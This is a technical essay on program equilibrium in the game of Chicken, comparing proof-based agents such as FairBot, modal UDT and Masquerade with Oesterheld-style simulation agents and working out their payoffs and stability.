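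The commenter assumed more than the argument needs. CarefulBot swerves only if a proof search fails, and as long as PA+m is consistent, whenever it proves that a search failed, the search did fail. If the search had found a proof, PA+m could check that proof and so also prove that the search succeeded, which would make PA+m inconsistent.

### AstuteBot

AstuteBot, the more elaborate agent in *Modal Chicken*, goes straight if PA+2 proves both that the opponent would be able to prove that AstuteBot goes straight and that the opponent would swerve after proving it. Otherwise it swerves. The post tentatively claims that AstuteBot goes straight against SwerveBot and BoldBot, making BoldBot swerve, and that it swerves against NerveBot and a copy of itself.

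A commenter objected that the post's informal description doesn't match the formal statements in brackets beside it. For example, where the description has "they swerve", the bracketed statement is that PA entails that they swerve. The post's faulty theorem about BoldBot also confuses a move with a provable move.

We worked out both versions with the stage procedure, taking the opponent's proofs to be in PA+1 as the post does. Each gives all five results that the post claims. The two versions differ against a CarefulBot that searches in PA:

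- **Following the words,** AstuteBot needs PA+2 to prove that CarefulBot swerves if PA+1 proves that AstuteBot goes straight. PA+2 does prove this, so AstuteBot goes straight and gets +1.
- **Following the brackets,** it needs PA+2 to prove that PA would then prove that CarefulBot swerves. That fails, because PA cannot prove CarefulBot's default move. Both players swerve and get 0.

The elaborate reasoning in the version that follows the rule's wording seems unnecessary. A CarefulBot that searches in PA+2 makes the same moves as that version against NerveBot, SwerveBot, a copy of itself and all four rules that search in PA.

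### Agent Simulates Predictor

*Modal Chicken* compares the match between BoldBot and AstuteBot to a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor. The philosopher Gary Drescher proposed the puzzle, and Vladimir Slepnev presented it in a 2011 forum post, *Example decision theory problem*. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

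In Drescher's version, the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, rather than on a simulation of the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, so it can work out whether the closed box contains the money. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, since that always gets $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that predictably took one box would have got $1,000,000.

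*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, which it credits to Slepnev. The agent searches all PA proofs for one showing that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

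The predictor's search always ends, so PA can prove what the prediction is. The agent can then prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and it takes both in either case. The predictor can prove in ZFC that the agent takes both, so it leaves the box empty.

The post also swaps the two searches, so that the agent looks through short ZFC proofs and the predictor looks through all PA proofs. The agent can no longer trace the prediction, but it can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A commenter suggests that taking both boxes may be right in the losing case, since the agent's proof system doesn't know that the predictor's is consistent.

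The stronger BoldBot resembles the losing agent more closely than AstuteBot does. It proves its opponent's move, treats that move as fixed and makes the best reply, which leaves it with −1. The comparison isn't exact, since two equally strong BoldBots would do even worse. AstuteBot is a poor comparison because it uses the stronger system and wins.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game that is closer to Chicken. Soares and Fallenstein described it in 2015 and credited it to Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human can write 9, and the agent, which foresees this, does best by writing 1.

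In a program game, a player with a powerful computer can still submit a program that searches for proofs in a weak system or doesn't search at all, and the opponent sees only the program. The agent in Drescher's puzzle has no such choice, because the predictor already knows how it will reason.

### When one player reads longer proofs

Real programs are more likely to differ in how long they search than in which axioms they use. Suppose two CarefulBots both search in PA, the weaker one checking proofs up to k characters long and the stronger one checking proofs up to K characters long. As in the match between copies, tracing the weaker player's limited search gives a PA proof of its move. Suppose this proof is at most K characters long.

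Exactly one of the two then swerves. If the weaker player swerves, the stronger one finds the trace and goes straight. If the weaker player goes straight, the stronger one swerves, because CarefulBot never crashes. But the weaker player goes straight only if it finds a short proof that the stronger player's enormous search fails. This would imply that PA has no proof of a contradiction within roughly K characters. Any proof of that must be long, by a finite version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the weaker player swerves when k is large and K is far larger.

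The same reasoning applies to two BoldBots. The stronger one proves which move the weaker one makes and does the opposite. The weaker one cannot prove that the stronger one goes straight, so it goes straight itself and wins.

Tracing the search requires a huge difference between the limits. Even with a two-character alphabet, there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters to check. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* adds that the obvious proof grows faster than the number of steps it traces, because each step may require writing out the machine's whole memory. There may be much shorter proofs that the weaker search fails, so a smaller difference might be enough.

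### An agent that uses both strengths

*Yet more modal combat* puts a weak and a strong search into a single agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter suggested the name ExploitBot. Translated to Chicken, it follows these steps:

1. If the weak system proves that the opponent swerves, go straight.
2. Otherwise, if the strong system proves that the opponent swerves, swerve.
3. Otherwise, go straight.

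ExploitBot takes advantage of opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove and cooperates with those whose cooperation is harder to prove. Like PrudentBot, it defects against unconditional cooperators, but it doesn't check how an opponent would treat a third party. According to the post, this is an advantage because a real opponent placed in such a hypothetical match might notice something odd and behave differently.

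A commenter asked how the design would carry over to Chicken, and the post's author had no answer yet. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, the stages give these payoffs against opponents that search in PA:

| Opponent | ExploitBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| NerveBot | −10 | −10 |
| SwerveBot | +1 | 0 |
| FairBot | −10 | 0 |
| CUPOD | +1 | +1 |
| BoldBot | +1 | −10 |
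| CarefulBot | 0 | +1 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 0 |

Two ExploitBots swerve against each other because PA cannot prove that they will, but PA+1 can. Their tie is stable for the same reason as FairBot's. ExploitBot swerves only after proving that its opponent does.

The post expects ExploitBot to cooperate with some FairBots. A commenter pointed out that ExploitBot fails to cooperate with a FairBot over PA if ExploitBot's own weak system is PA. With unlimited searches, the same is true for a FairBot over any sound system. If the FairBot swerved, it would have found a proof that ExploitBot swerves, and PA could check that proof and conclude that the FairBot swerves. ExploitBot's weak search would find this conclusion, and ExploitBot would go straight, which contradicts the FairBot's proof. Both therefore go straight.

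The post also suggests using PA for both searches and making the strong one long enough to check every proof the weak one could find. In that version, ExploitBot might swerve with a FairBot whose proof is too long for the weak search to check. Without such limits, a population could settle on either FairBot or ExploitBot, because each ties with its own copy but loses 10 points when it meets the other. If the payoffs for crashing and for yielding alone were swapped, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would lose only 1 point when they met.

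## An agent that searches for proofs about its own payoff

FairBot and the other rules that search for proofs ignore payoffs, so they would make the same moves whether they lost 10 points or 10,000 in a crash. A program could instead read the payoff table and search for a proof of what each of its moves would earn.

The best-known program of this kind comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its own program wherever that program runs. Vladimir Slepnev first made the idea precise for a program that searches for proofs. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, restated it using □ statements; cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name. Decision theorists call the restated version modal UDT. We'll call it the maximiser. Its rule is:

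> For each payoff, from best to worst, go through the moves. If PA proves "if I make this move, I get this payoff", make that move.

For each payoff, our maximiser considers going straight before swerving. It first tries to prove "if I go straight, I get +1", then "if I swerve, I get +1", then "if I go straight, I get 0", and so on down to −10. If it proves none of these statements, it makes a default move.

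This rule refers to the maximiser's own move as well as its opponent's, but always inside a □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn such a program into a logical formula and why only one pattern of moves satisfies it. The stage procedure therefore works as before.

### Three matches that go well

**Against SwerveBot**, PA proves that the opponent swerves, so it proves "if I go straight, I get +1". The maximiser goes straight and gets +1.

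**Against NerveBot**, going straight always causes a crash. PA could prove "if I go straight, I get +1" only by proving that the maximiser doesn't go straight. Let p be the statement that the maximiser swerves. The maximiser goes straight if PA proves p. Otherwise it works down the list and swerves, at the latest when it reaches "if I swerve, I get −1", which PA proves. This gives p ↔ ¬□p, the same sentence that describes CarefulBot against its copy. p is true for the same reason, so the maximiser swerves and gets −1.

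**Against its own copy**, the maximiser can prove that the two moves are the same, so it will crash if it goes straight and tie if it swerves. As before, PA could prove "if I go straight, I get +1" only by proving that the maximiser swerves, so the rule reduces to p ↔ ¬□p. Both copies swerve and get 0.

The maximiser has no special instruction for copies. A comment on cousin_it's post points out that the maximiser never has to find itself in the world, because it treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy.

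### The match with FairBot

FairBot swerves only if PA proves that the maximiser swerves. The stages go like this:

| Stage | First statement that counts as provable | Maximiser | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | going straight gets +1 | straight | swerves |
| 1 | going straight gets +1 | straight | straight |
| 2 | swerving gets +1 | swerves | straight |
| 3 onwards | swerving gets −1 | swerves | straight |

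Before stage 1, the maximiser has gone straight only once, at stage 0, and it got +1. At stage 1 it goes straight again and crashes, which rules out "if I go straight, I get +1". At stage 2 it has not yet swerved, so any claim about the payoff from swerving counts as provable, even that it is +1. The maximiser swerves alone at stage 2 and at every later stage.

The maximiser gets −1 and FairBot gets +1, even though both could have swerved. SwerveBot, which does no reasoning, gets 0 against FairBot.

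We can also see why without the stages. Suppose PA proved that the maximiser swerves. Then PA would also prove "if I go straight, I get +1", because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The maximiser would find that proof and go straight. So PA never proves that the maximiser swerves, and FairBot never swerves against it. Giving the maximiser a stronger proof system doesn't help, because the stronger system also proves everything PA proves.

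Two copies tie only because PA can prove that their moves are equal. PA cannot prove this about the maximiser and FairBot, because FairBot's move depends on what PA can prove about the maximiser. A much smaller difference also breaks the tie. If one maximiser searches in PA+1 and the other in PA, the stronger one goes straight and the weaker one swerves, as with two CarefulBots.

The maximiser loses to FairBot but beats BoldBot. It goes straight at every stage of its match with BoldBot, and BoldBot can prove this. No modal agent can get both 0 from FairBot and +1 from BoldBot when those two search in PA. This is because FairBot swerves only against agents that swerve at every stage, while BoldBot swerves only against agents that go straight at every stage. A modal agent can't do both, since every search succeeds at stage 0 and so it makes the same first move against every opponent.

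The order in which the maximiser tries its moves determines its move at stage 0. If it tried swerving first, it would crash with BoldBot, and FairBot would still go straight against it.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

The proof that going straight would get +1 is spurious because it relies only on the fact that the maximiser won't go straight. If PA proves that an agent won't do X, PA also proves "if the agent does X, it gets Y" for every Y. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, argues that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of such "what if" statements about logically impossible events. Proof search is one of the two approaches it discusses.

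A spurious proof can make its own conclusion come true. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. A malicious proof searcher can then mislead the agent with a perfectly valid proof. In Chicken, suppose such an agent plays SwerveBot, and the searcher looks for a proof of this claim:

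> If I swerve, I get 0, and if I go straight, I get −10.

1. If PA proves the claim, the searcher hands over the proof. The agent checks it and swerves.
2. Since the agent swerves against SwerveBot, it gets 0, so the first half of the claim is true.
3. The agent doesn't go straight, so the second half is true as well.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves the claim, the claim is true". By Löb's theorem, PA proves the claim.

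The agent therefore swerves and gets 0, when going straight would have won. Nothing it checked was false.

Slepnev's earlier version of the maximiser, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, has a safeguard against this. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that says whether any given program ever stops, so the agent can use it to find out whether a proof exists. The agent follows three steps:

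1. If PA proves that the agent will not make some move, make that move.
2. Otherwise, for each move, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it. If some move has no such payoff, give up.
3. Make the move with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", and shares only its name with the game. With this rule, PA can never prove that the agent won't make a particular move, because the agent would then make it and PA would have proved something false. Each of the spurious proofs above starts from the fact that the agent won't make some move, so the rule blocks them.

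Slepnev uses this to show that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves that taking one box gets $1,000,000. If it also proved that taking one box gets $42, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take one box, and the chicken rule would make the agent take one box anyway. The agent therefore finds only the genuine payoffs and chooses the larger one.

The maximiser doesn't have an explicit chicken rule, but its search order has a similar effect. If PA proved that the maximiser won't make some move, PA would also prove that the move gets +1, and the maximiser would find that statement near the top of its list. Spurious proofs can still exist. For example, PA proves that the maximiser goes straight against SwerveBot, and so also proves "if I swerve, I get +1". This does no harm, because the maximiser already gets +1 by going straight. In a comment on cousin_it's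 post, Benja Fallenstein makes the general point that in "fair" problems, where each move provably leads to some outcome, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications.

The match with FairBot isn't fair in this sense. PA proves that swerving gets −1, but it proves no payoff for going straight, because the maximiser went straight at both stage 0 and stage 1, winning the first time and crashing the second. Slepnev's earlier agent also finds no payoff for going straight against FairBot, so it gives up at step 2 without making a move.

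Slepnev acknowledged this kind of difficulty. According to the post, its result carries over to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but Slepnev wrote in the comments that moves without a provable payoff often come up in non-symmetric games with several players, and did not claim a good solution for those. According to another comment, the problem is trivial for two identical agents with identical payoffs and moderately difficult for different agents, where the existing solutions work only because they favour one outcome from the start, as FairBot favours cooperation. For players with different payoffs, the comment reads, "we have no foothold at all".

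The chicken rule also makes opponents that rely on proofs harder to deal with. PA can never prove that an agent following the rule will swerve, or that it will go straight, so FairBot and BoldBot both go straight against such an agent.

### What the maximiser gets wrong about going straight

The chicken rule stops PA from proving that a move won't happen, but it doesn't ensure that the proofs about that move are sensible. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example in which one action gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other always gets 5. The agent takes the first action only if PA proves that doing so gets 10.

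A similar opponent for Chicken is a program that swerves unless PA is inconsistent. It always swerves, so going straight would win. But PA cannot prove that the opponent swerves, and the maximiser swerves too. PA even proves "if I go straight, I crash", because the maximiser goes straight only at stage 0, the case where PA is inconsistent, and the opponent goes straight there as well. In effect, the maximiser evaluates going straight by what would happen if PA were inconsistent.

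A maximiser that searches in PA+1 ignores stage 0, so it goes straight and wins. More generally, a maximiser that searches in a strong enough PA+n gets the best payoff available against any opponent whose move depends only on which move the maximiser actually makes. This result doesn't cover FairBot, because FairBot responds to what PA can prove about the maximiser's move.

As a last resort, the maximiser also goes straight if the only thing it can prove is that going straight causes a crash. This happens against a program that swerves only if PA+1 is consistent and PA+2 is not. That program never actually swerves, but it does swerve at stage 2, after going straight at stage 1. The maximiser swerves at both stages, so it cannot prove any payoff for swerving. It then looks for a proof of "if I go straight, I get −10", finds one and crashes.

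We can easily fix this for Chicken by removing the two statements about −10 from the list and making swerving the default. The maximiser then goes straight only if PA proves that going straight gets +1, or proves that the maximiser swerves. We have already ruled out a proof that the maximiser swerves. If PA proves that going straight gets +1, the opponent does swerve. The repaired maximiser therefore never crashes, whatever program it meets.

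Its payoffs are now the same as CarefulBot's against all six programs in the earlier table:

| | NerveBot | SwerveBot | FairBot | CUPOD | BoldBot | CarefulBot | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired maximiser** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the match with CUPOD depends on the repair. In that match, the original maximiser can't prove anything useful, so it makes its default move, while CUPOD swerves. The maximiser gets +1 if its default is to go straight and 0 if its default is to swerve.

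So a program that starts from the payoffs plays Chicken much as CarefulBot does. The original maximiser has the advantage of adapting to the payoff table. If we swap the −1 and the −10 to get a Prisoner's Dilemma, it goes straight against NerveBot and still cooperates with its copy, whereas CarefulBot would still yield to NerveBot. In Chicken, though, the maximiser shares CarefulBot's weakness of swerving against NerveBot, so the tie between two maximisers is not an equilibrium.

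### Masquerade

Patrick LaVictoire tried a different approach with Masquerade, an algorithm that takes any payoff table and the opponent's source code and looks for a simple agent worth imitating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he wanted it to defect against DefectBot and CooperateBot, and to cooperate with FairBot and with itself. He did not allow it to do this by recognising particular opponents or its own code.

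Masquerade has a short list of simple agents, called masks. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the masks are DefectBot and FairBot. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each mask, search for a proof of what the mask and the opponent would do against each other.
2. Pick the mask that gets the best payoff.
3. If that payoff is better than mutual defection, search for a proof that the opponent would make the same move against Masquerade as it makes against the mask. If there is one, make the mask's move.
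4. Otherwise, defect.

The check in step 3 matters because an opponent might cooperate with FairBot but defect against a program that only imitates it.

LaVictoire withdrew the first version after finding a flaw. To work out what FairBot would do, Masquerade sometimes had to wait until FairBot's search had failed, which required a stronger proof system than FairBot's. FairBot then couldn't prove what Masquerade would do, so the two could not cooperate.

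The repaired version makes two changes. FairBot now searches PA, PA+1 and so on in order, looking at each level first for a proof that the opponent cooperates and then for a proof that the opponent defects. Other programs can therefore prove its move without a stronger system than FairBot has. Masquerade also leaves out masks that might get stuck against each other, such as FairBot and an agent that does the opposite. With these changes, PA+3 proves that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate, and PA+4 proves that two Masquerades do. A reader found a gap in the first of these proofs, and another filled it.

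Masquerade's default move comes from a Nash equilibrium, and LaVictoire wanted to guarantee that if the opponent gets at least its payoff from that equilibrium, Masquerade does too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of default is clear because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An opponent can push Masquerade below the payoff for mutual defection only by accepting less than that payoff itself.

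For other games, LaVictoire proposed using every constant move as a mask, together with every deal that improves on the default equilibrium for both players. Chicken has three equilibria to choose from, and each produces a different Masquerade:

| Default | Masquerade's behaviour | Against NerveBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, expecting the other to swerve | always goes straight | −10 | −10 |
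| Swerve, expecting the other to go straight | goes straight only if it proves that the other swerves | −1 | 0 |
| Go straight one time in ten | swerves if it can agree on a tie, otherwise randomises | −1.9 | 0 |

We worked out these results by applying the proposal to Chicken. For the 0 in the last row, we assumed that the Prisoner's Dilemma proof also works for Chicken.

With the first default, Masquerade expects +1, and no mask can improve on that, so it becomes a NerveBot. The guarantee holds because any opponent that gets at least −1 must have swerved and let Masquerade win. But the guarantee doesn't protect Masquerade against an opponent that also goes straight, such as its own copy. With the second default, the guarantee is only that Masquerade gets at least −1 when its opponent gets +1, which is true of any pair of moves in Chicken. This version's actual protection, like CarefulBot's,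 is that it never crashes.

The guarantee fails for the third default. With that default, Masquerade averages −1.9 against NerveBot, as the softened FairBot does, and NerveBot gets the same payoff as in the mixed equilibrium.

Someone still has to choose the default, and each player wants to be the one whose default is going straight. If both choose it, they crash. LaVictoire expected bargaining to be a problem for any agent of this kind, because players would always have ways to outdo one another.

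## Players that simulate each other

A program could find out what its opponent does by running it, but two programs that both try this never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability e, it makes a fixed move without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and responds to the resulting move.

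When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations. The first runs the second, which usually runs the first again, but every program in the chain has a probability e of stopping it. A chain contains exactly n simulations with probability e(1 − e)ⁿ, so the average is (1 − e)/e, or nine simulations when e = 0.1. For that e, about one chain in 38,000 reaches 100 simulations. The probability that a chain never ends is zero.

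Oesterheld compares these programs to strategies for a repeated game. The fixed move is like a first round, in which a player knows nothing about the other, and each response is like a reply to the previous round. Any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can become such a program, although the earlier rounds are only simulated.

### A simulator that copies

Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. In Chicken, the program swerves with probability ε and otherwise copies, so we'll call it the copying simulator.

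Two copying simulators always swerve. The last program in the chain makes a fixed move, which is to swerve. The program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. If the fixed move were to go straight, then by the same argument two copies would always crash, much as two copies of CUPOD do.

Against NerveBot, the copying simulator swerves with probability e and crashes with probability 1 − e. For e = 0.1 it averages −9.1, slightly better than FairBot's −10. NerveBot's player averages −8.9, so replacing one of two copying simulators with NerveBot is a bad idea.

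A subtler replacement does pay, though only just. Suppose a program goes straight against the copying simulator with probability r, choosing at random each time it runs. The simulator sees a separate run, so it goes straight with probability (1 − e)r, independently of the program's real move. The program's average payoff is then

er − 10(1 − e)r²,

which is positive when r is small enough. Going straight once in a while wins 1 point each time, while the simulator's retaliation costs 1 point and comes slightly less often. For e = 0.1, the best the program can do is to go straight about once in 180 plays, for an average gain of 0.0003.

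So the tie between two copying simulators is not quite an equilibrium in Chicken. We derived this from the payoffs used here, in which a player loses exactly as much by swerving alone as it gains by winning. If a player lost 2 points by swerving alone, the tie would be stable for any e up to 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player loses three times as much by being cheated as it gains by cheating, and there the tie is stable for e up to 2/3.

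The copying simulator also swerves with SwerveBot, giving up the +1 it would get by going straight. Filan (2026) raised the corresponding complaint about the Prisoner's Dilemma with Oesterheld in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, and Oesterheld wasn't sure that it was a fault. A clever opponent might choose at random between SwerveBot, a second program that swerves only with those who swerve with SwerveBot, a third that checks how players behave against the second, and so on. A player that goes straight against SwerveBot then risks meeting the second program, which will go straight against it. Oesterheld conceded that many entries in a real tournament don't work, and that a player should mostly try to exploit them.

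### A simulator that does the opposite

Copying a known move is the wrong reply in Chicken. A natural alternative is the opposing simulator, which swerves with probability e and otherwise does the opposite of what it sees. The results for this player and the other Chicken results in this section follow from the rules and are not in the literature.

It always swerves against NerveBot, because its fixed move and its response are both to swerve. Against SwerveBot, it goes straight with probability 1 − e. It never crashes with any deterministic opponent that it can simulate to the end, because the move it sees is the move the opponent makes.

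Its copy is not deterministic. The last program in the chain swerves, the one before it goes straight, the one before that swerves, and the moves keep alternating back to the start. The program therefore swerves when its chain contains an even number of simulations. If s is the probability of that, then

s = e + (1 − e)(1 − s), which gives s = 1/(2 − e).

The first term covers a program that stops at once, and the second covers one that looks and sees its copy go straight. For e = 0.1, s is about 0.526. Each player runs its own chain with its own random draws, so the two moves are independent:

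| Outcome of 100 plays | Two opposing simulators, e = 0.1 | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 27.7 | 81 |
| Only one swerves | 49.9 | 18 |
| Crash | 22.4 | 1 |
| Average payoff to each | −2.24 | −0.1 |

Making e smaller lengthens the chains and makes the result worse. As e approaches zero, each player's move approaches a fair coin toss, the crash rate rises toward 25%, and the average payoff falls toward −2.5. To crash as rarely as in the mixed equilibrium, the program would need e = 8/9, so it would swerve without simulating the other player eight times in nine.

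A simulator that runs a randomising opponent once sees only one of its possible moves, and the real move may be different. Against a driver who goes straight 47% of the time, the best reply is always to swerve, because going straight has an average payoff of −4.2. But a simulator that sees the driver swerve in its one run goes straight.

Running the opponent several times would give a better estimate, but each run can start more runs. If each program stops with probability e and otherwise runs its opponent twice, every call leads to 2(1 − e) further calls on average, which is more than one when e is below 1/2. A player whose opponent doesn't simulate could run it thousands of times without this problem.

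A more cautious response helps without extra runs. Suppose the program swerves when its simulated opponent goes straight, but goes straight only about one time in eight when its simulated opponent swerves. With e = 0.1, two copies then each go straight one time in ten, which matches the mixed equilibrium. The program still always swerves against NerveBot, so it cannot be part of a stable tie.

### Simulators against programs that search for proofs

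Programs that use different methods may well meet. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the copying simulator and FairBot cooperate. With the moves renamed, let p be the statement that the simulator swerves against FairBot:

1. By FairBot's rule, if PA proves p, FairBot swerves.
2. If FairBot swerves, the simulator swerves too, whether it makes its fixed move or copies.
3. PA therefore proves "□p implies p", and by Löb's theorem it proves p.
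4. FairBot finds this proof and swerves, so the simulator does as well.

PA has to reason about a program that randomises, but this is easy here. Oesterheld treats the randomness as an endless string of bits that the program receives as input. The proof then needs only two cases, one for strings that trigger the fixed move and one for all the others. (A simulator could never finish running a FairBot with an unlimited search, so a real match would need the bounded version.)

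Oesterheld says that playing against the copying simulator is like playing against a copy. For example, CIMCIC, a rule from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a program that copies, that statement follows directly from the opponent's rule, without Löb's theorem.

The moves carry over to Chicken, but only part of the equilibrium does. The player using the copying simulator against FairBot cannot gain by switching programs, since no program gets more than 0 against FairBot. But the player using FairBot against the simulator can make the same tiny gain as before by switching to the program that occasionally goes straight.

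PrudentBot's test of how its opponent treats DefectBot needs adjusting, because the copying simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability e. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept any opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulator then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − e. If θ is higher, PrudentBot goes straight in Chicken, and the two crash nine times in ten when e = 0.1.

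Both simulators use e = 0.1 in the payoffs below. The proof-based programs search for proofs in PA and count a move as proved only if the proof covers every random draw.

| Opponent | Copying simulator's payoff | Opposing simulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| NerveBot | −9.1 | −1 |
| SwerveBot | 0 | +0.9 |
| FairBot | 0 | −1 |
| CUPOD | 0 | +0.9 |
| BoldBot | −9.1 | −1 |
| CarefulBot | 0 | −1 |
| Copying simulator | 0 | −2.18 |
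| Opposing simulator | −2.27 | −2.24 |

CUPOD crashes with its own copy but ties with the copying simulator, where both swerve. CUPOD goes straight only if it proves that its opponent is certain to go straight, and it can't prove this about the simulator, which sometimes swerves without first simulating its opponent.

The opposing simulator loses to four of the six programs that don't simulate, including CarefulBot, which only ties with its own copy. If CarefulBot goes straight, the simulator swerves, and PA can prove this. So if PA proves that CarefulBot goes straight, it also proves that the simulator swerves, which is the proof CarefulBot needs to go straight. By Löb's theorem, CarefulBot does go straight, and the simulator predicts this and swerves. Brams's omniscient player has the same disadvantage.

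### Which method costs less

Oesterheld presented simulation partly as an alternative to proof search that takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can take less computation than simulation if the program first tries hypotheses that would end the loop of programs reasoning about each other.

Filan noted in the interview that two FairBots need only the proof that Löb's theorem supplies, whereas the work two simulators do grows like 1/e. For e = 0.001, a chain contains 999 simulations on average, all repeating the same exchange. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a program could first analyse the opponent's code, recognise that the two will only call each other until one stops, and draw the length of the chain at random without running it. For two copying simulators, the length doesn't affect the outcome, so the program can swerve immediately.

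Both shortcuts depend on recognising what kind of program the opponent is. If the opponent is a familiar type, a stored proof or a simplified simulation can settle the match almost at once. If it isn't, simulation has the advantage of not requiring the player to understand the opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, which can be run even though it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

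A player that simulates its opponent must decide when to give up. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It can run out of time against a copying simulator that would have cooperated. In Chicken, a BudgetBot that goes straight when time runs out may crash needlessly. If it swerves instead, any program can beat it by wasting a second before going straight. A commenter suggests giving each match a fixed allowance of computing steps, which programs share with the simulations they start.

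The same post tries to avoid nested simulation by testing how the opponent treats a program that always cooperates. The test takes very little time, but the opponent can read the code of the program it is facing, so it can behave well in the test and differently in the real match. The post's second attempt replaces each simulation of the tester in the opponent's code with "cooperate" and checks whether the edited program could still defect. Two copies of this tester defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation to replace and neither can work out what the other will do.

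### Remembering more than one round

An occasional defector can exploit the copying simulator slightly because its punishment is so mild. In a repeated game, a player could use a grim trigger, which punishes a single defection for the rest of the game. Oesterheld's original program can't do this because it has access to only one earlier move.

Cooper and colleagues remove this limit by giving both programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If there are none, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the list. A program that receives the list with its first number removed behaves as if it were one round earlier. All the simulations stop at the same number in the list, so a program can reconstruct the whole history of the imaginary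 game.

Many of these simulations repeat one another. If the programs don't store results, their average running time is infinite for small e, even though they finish with probability 1. Saving and reusing each result makes the average time finite, and it then grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/e, provided that choosing a move from the history is fast.

In Chicken, a grim trigger removes the incentive to defect. The program swerves until its opponent goes straight in some simulated round, then goes straight in every later round. A defector gains 1 point once, then loses at least 1 in each remaining round. With e = 0.1, nine rounds remain on average, so the defector loses more than it gains. The tie is stable for any e up to 1/2. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for shared randomness. Such programs can support any average payoffs that a shared lottery could produce,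 as long as each player gets strictly more than the threat point, which in Chicken is −1.

Shared randomness doesn't help every program. Two opposing simulators that use the same list have chains of the same length, so they always make the same move. They crash 47% of the time and average −4.7, compared with a 22% crash rate when they draw separately.

The scheme also requires the players to agree on some things beforehand. Oesterheld said in the interview that the programs still halt if they use different values of e, but that the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game. Programs must also treat private randomising as an offence, because otherwise a player could use random numbers that the other cannot predict to decide whether to defect.

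If the players have only private random numbers, each simulates a different history. Oesterheld called the back-and-forth in these simulations "complete fiction", since the other player never took part in it. Cooper and colleagues give a game for three pirates in which this mismatch makes full cooperation unstable, and they show that no simulation-based programs can achieve Tennenholtz's full folk theorem without shared randomness. Their programs do achieve a folk theorem for payoffs strictly above the threat point in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Chicken isn't such a game, because going straight raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other swerves, and the other going straight lowers it by 1 if the player swerves, but when both go straight each gets −10 instead of the sum, 0.

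With private random numbers, a defector can still exploit the original weakness in Chicken, even against a grim trigger. A program like Cooper and colleagues' still stops at once with probability e, and it must swerve when it stops if it is to tie with certainty. A defector can use one random number to decide whether to go straight in every round or in none. The other player catches this with probability at most 1 − e, so rare defections still bring a tiny profit.

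A different simulator removes this weakness without shared random numbers. Half the time, it swerves without simulating the opponent. The other half, it runs the opponent twice, with fresh random draws, and goes straight if either run does. Two copies always swerve. Against a program that goes straight with probability r, the simulator goes straight with probability r − r²/2, so the program's average payoff is −9.5r² + 5r³. This is negative for every r above zero, so the tie is stable.

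The drawback is running time, because each call leads to exactly one further call on average, which is the borderline case for a branching process. The simulations end with probability 1, but their average number is infinite. A program that ran its opponent less than once on average would finish sooner, but it would retaliate less often than a rare defector goes straight, so the defector would profit again.

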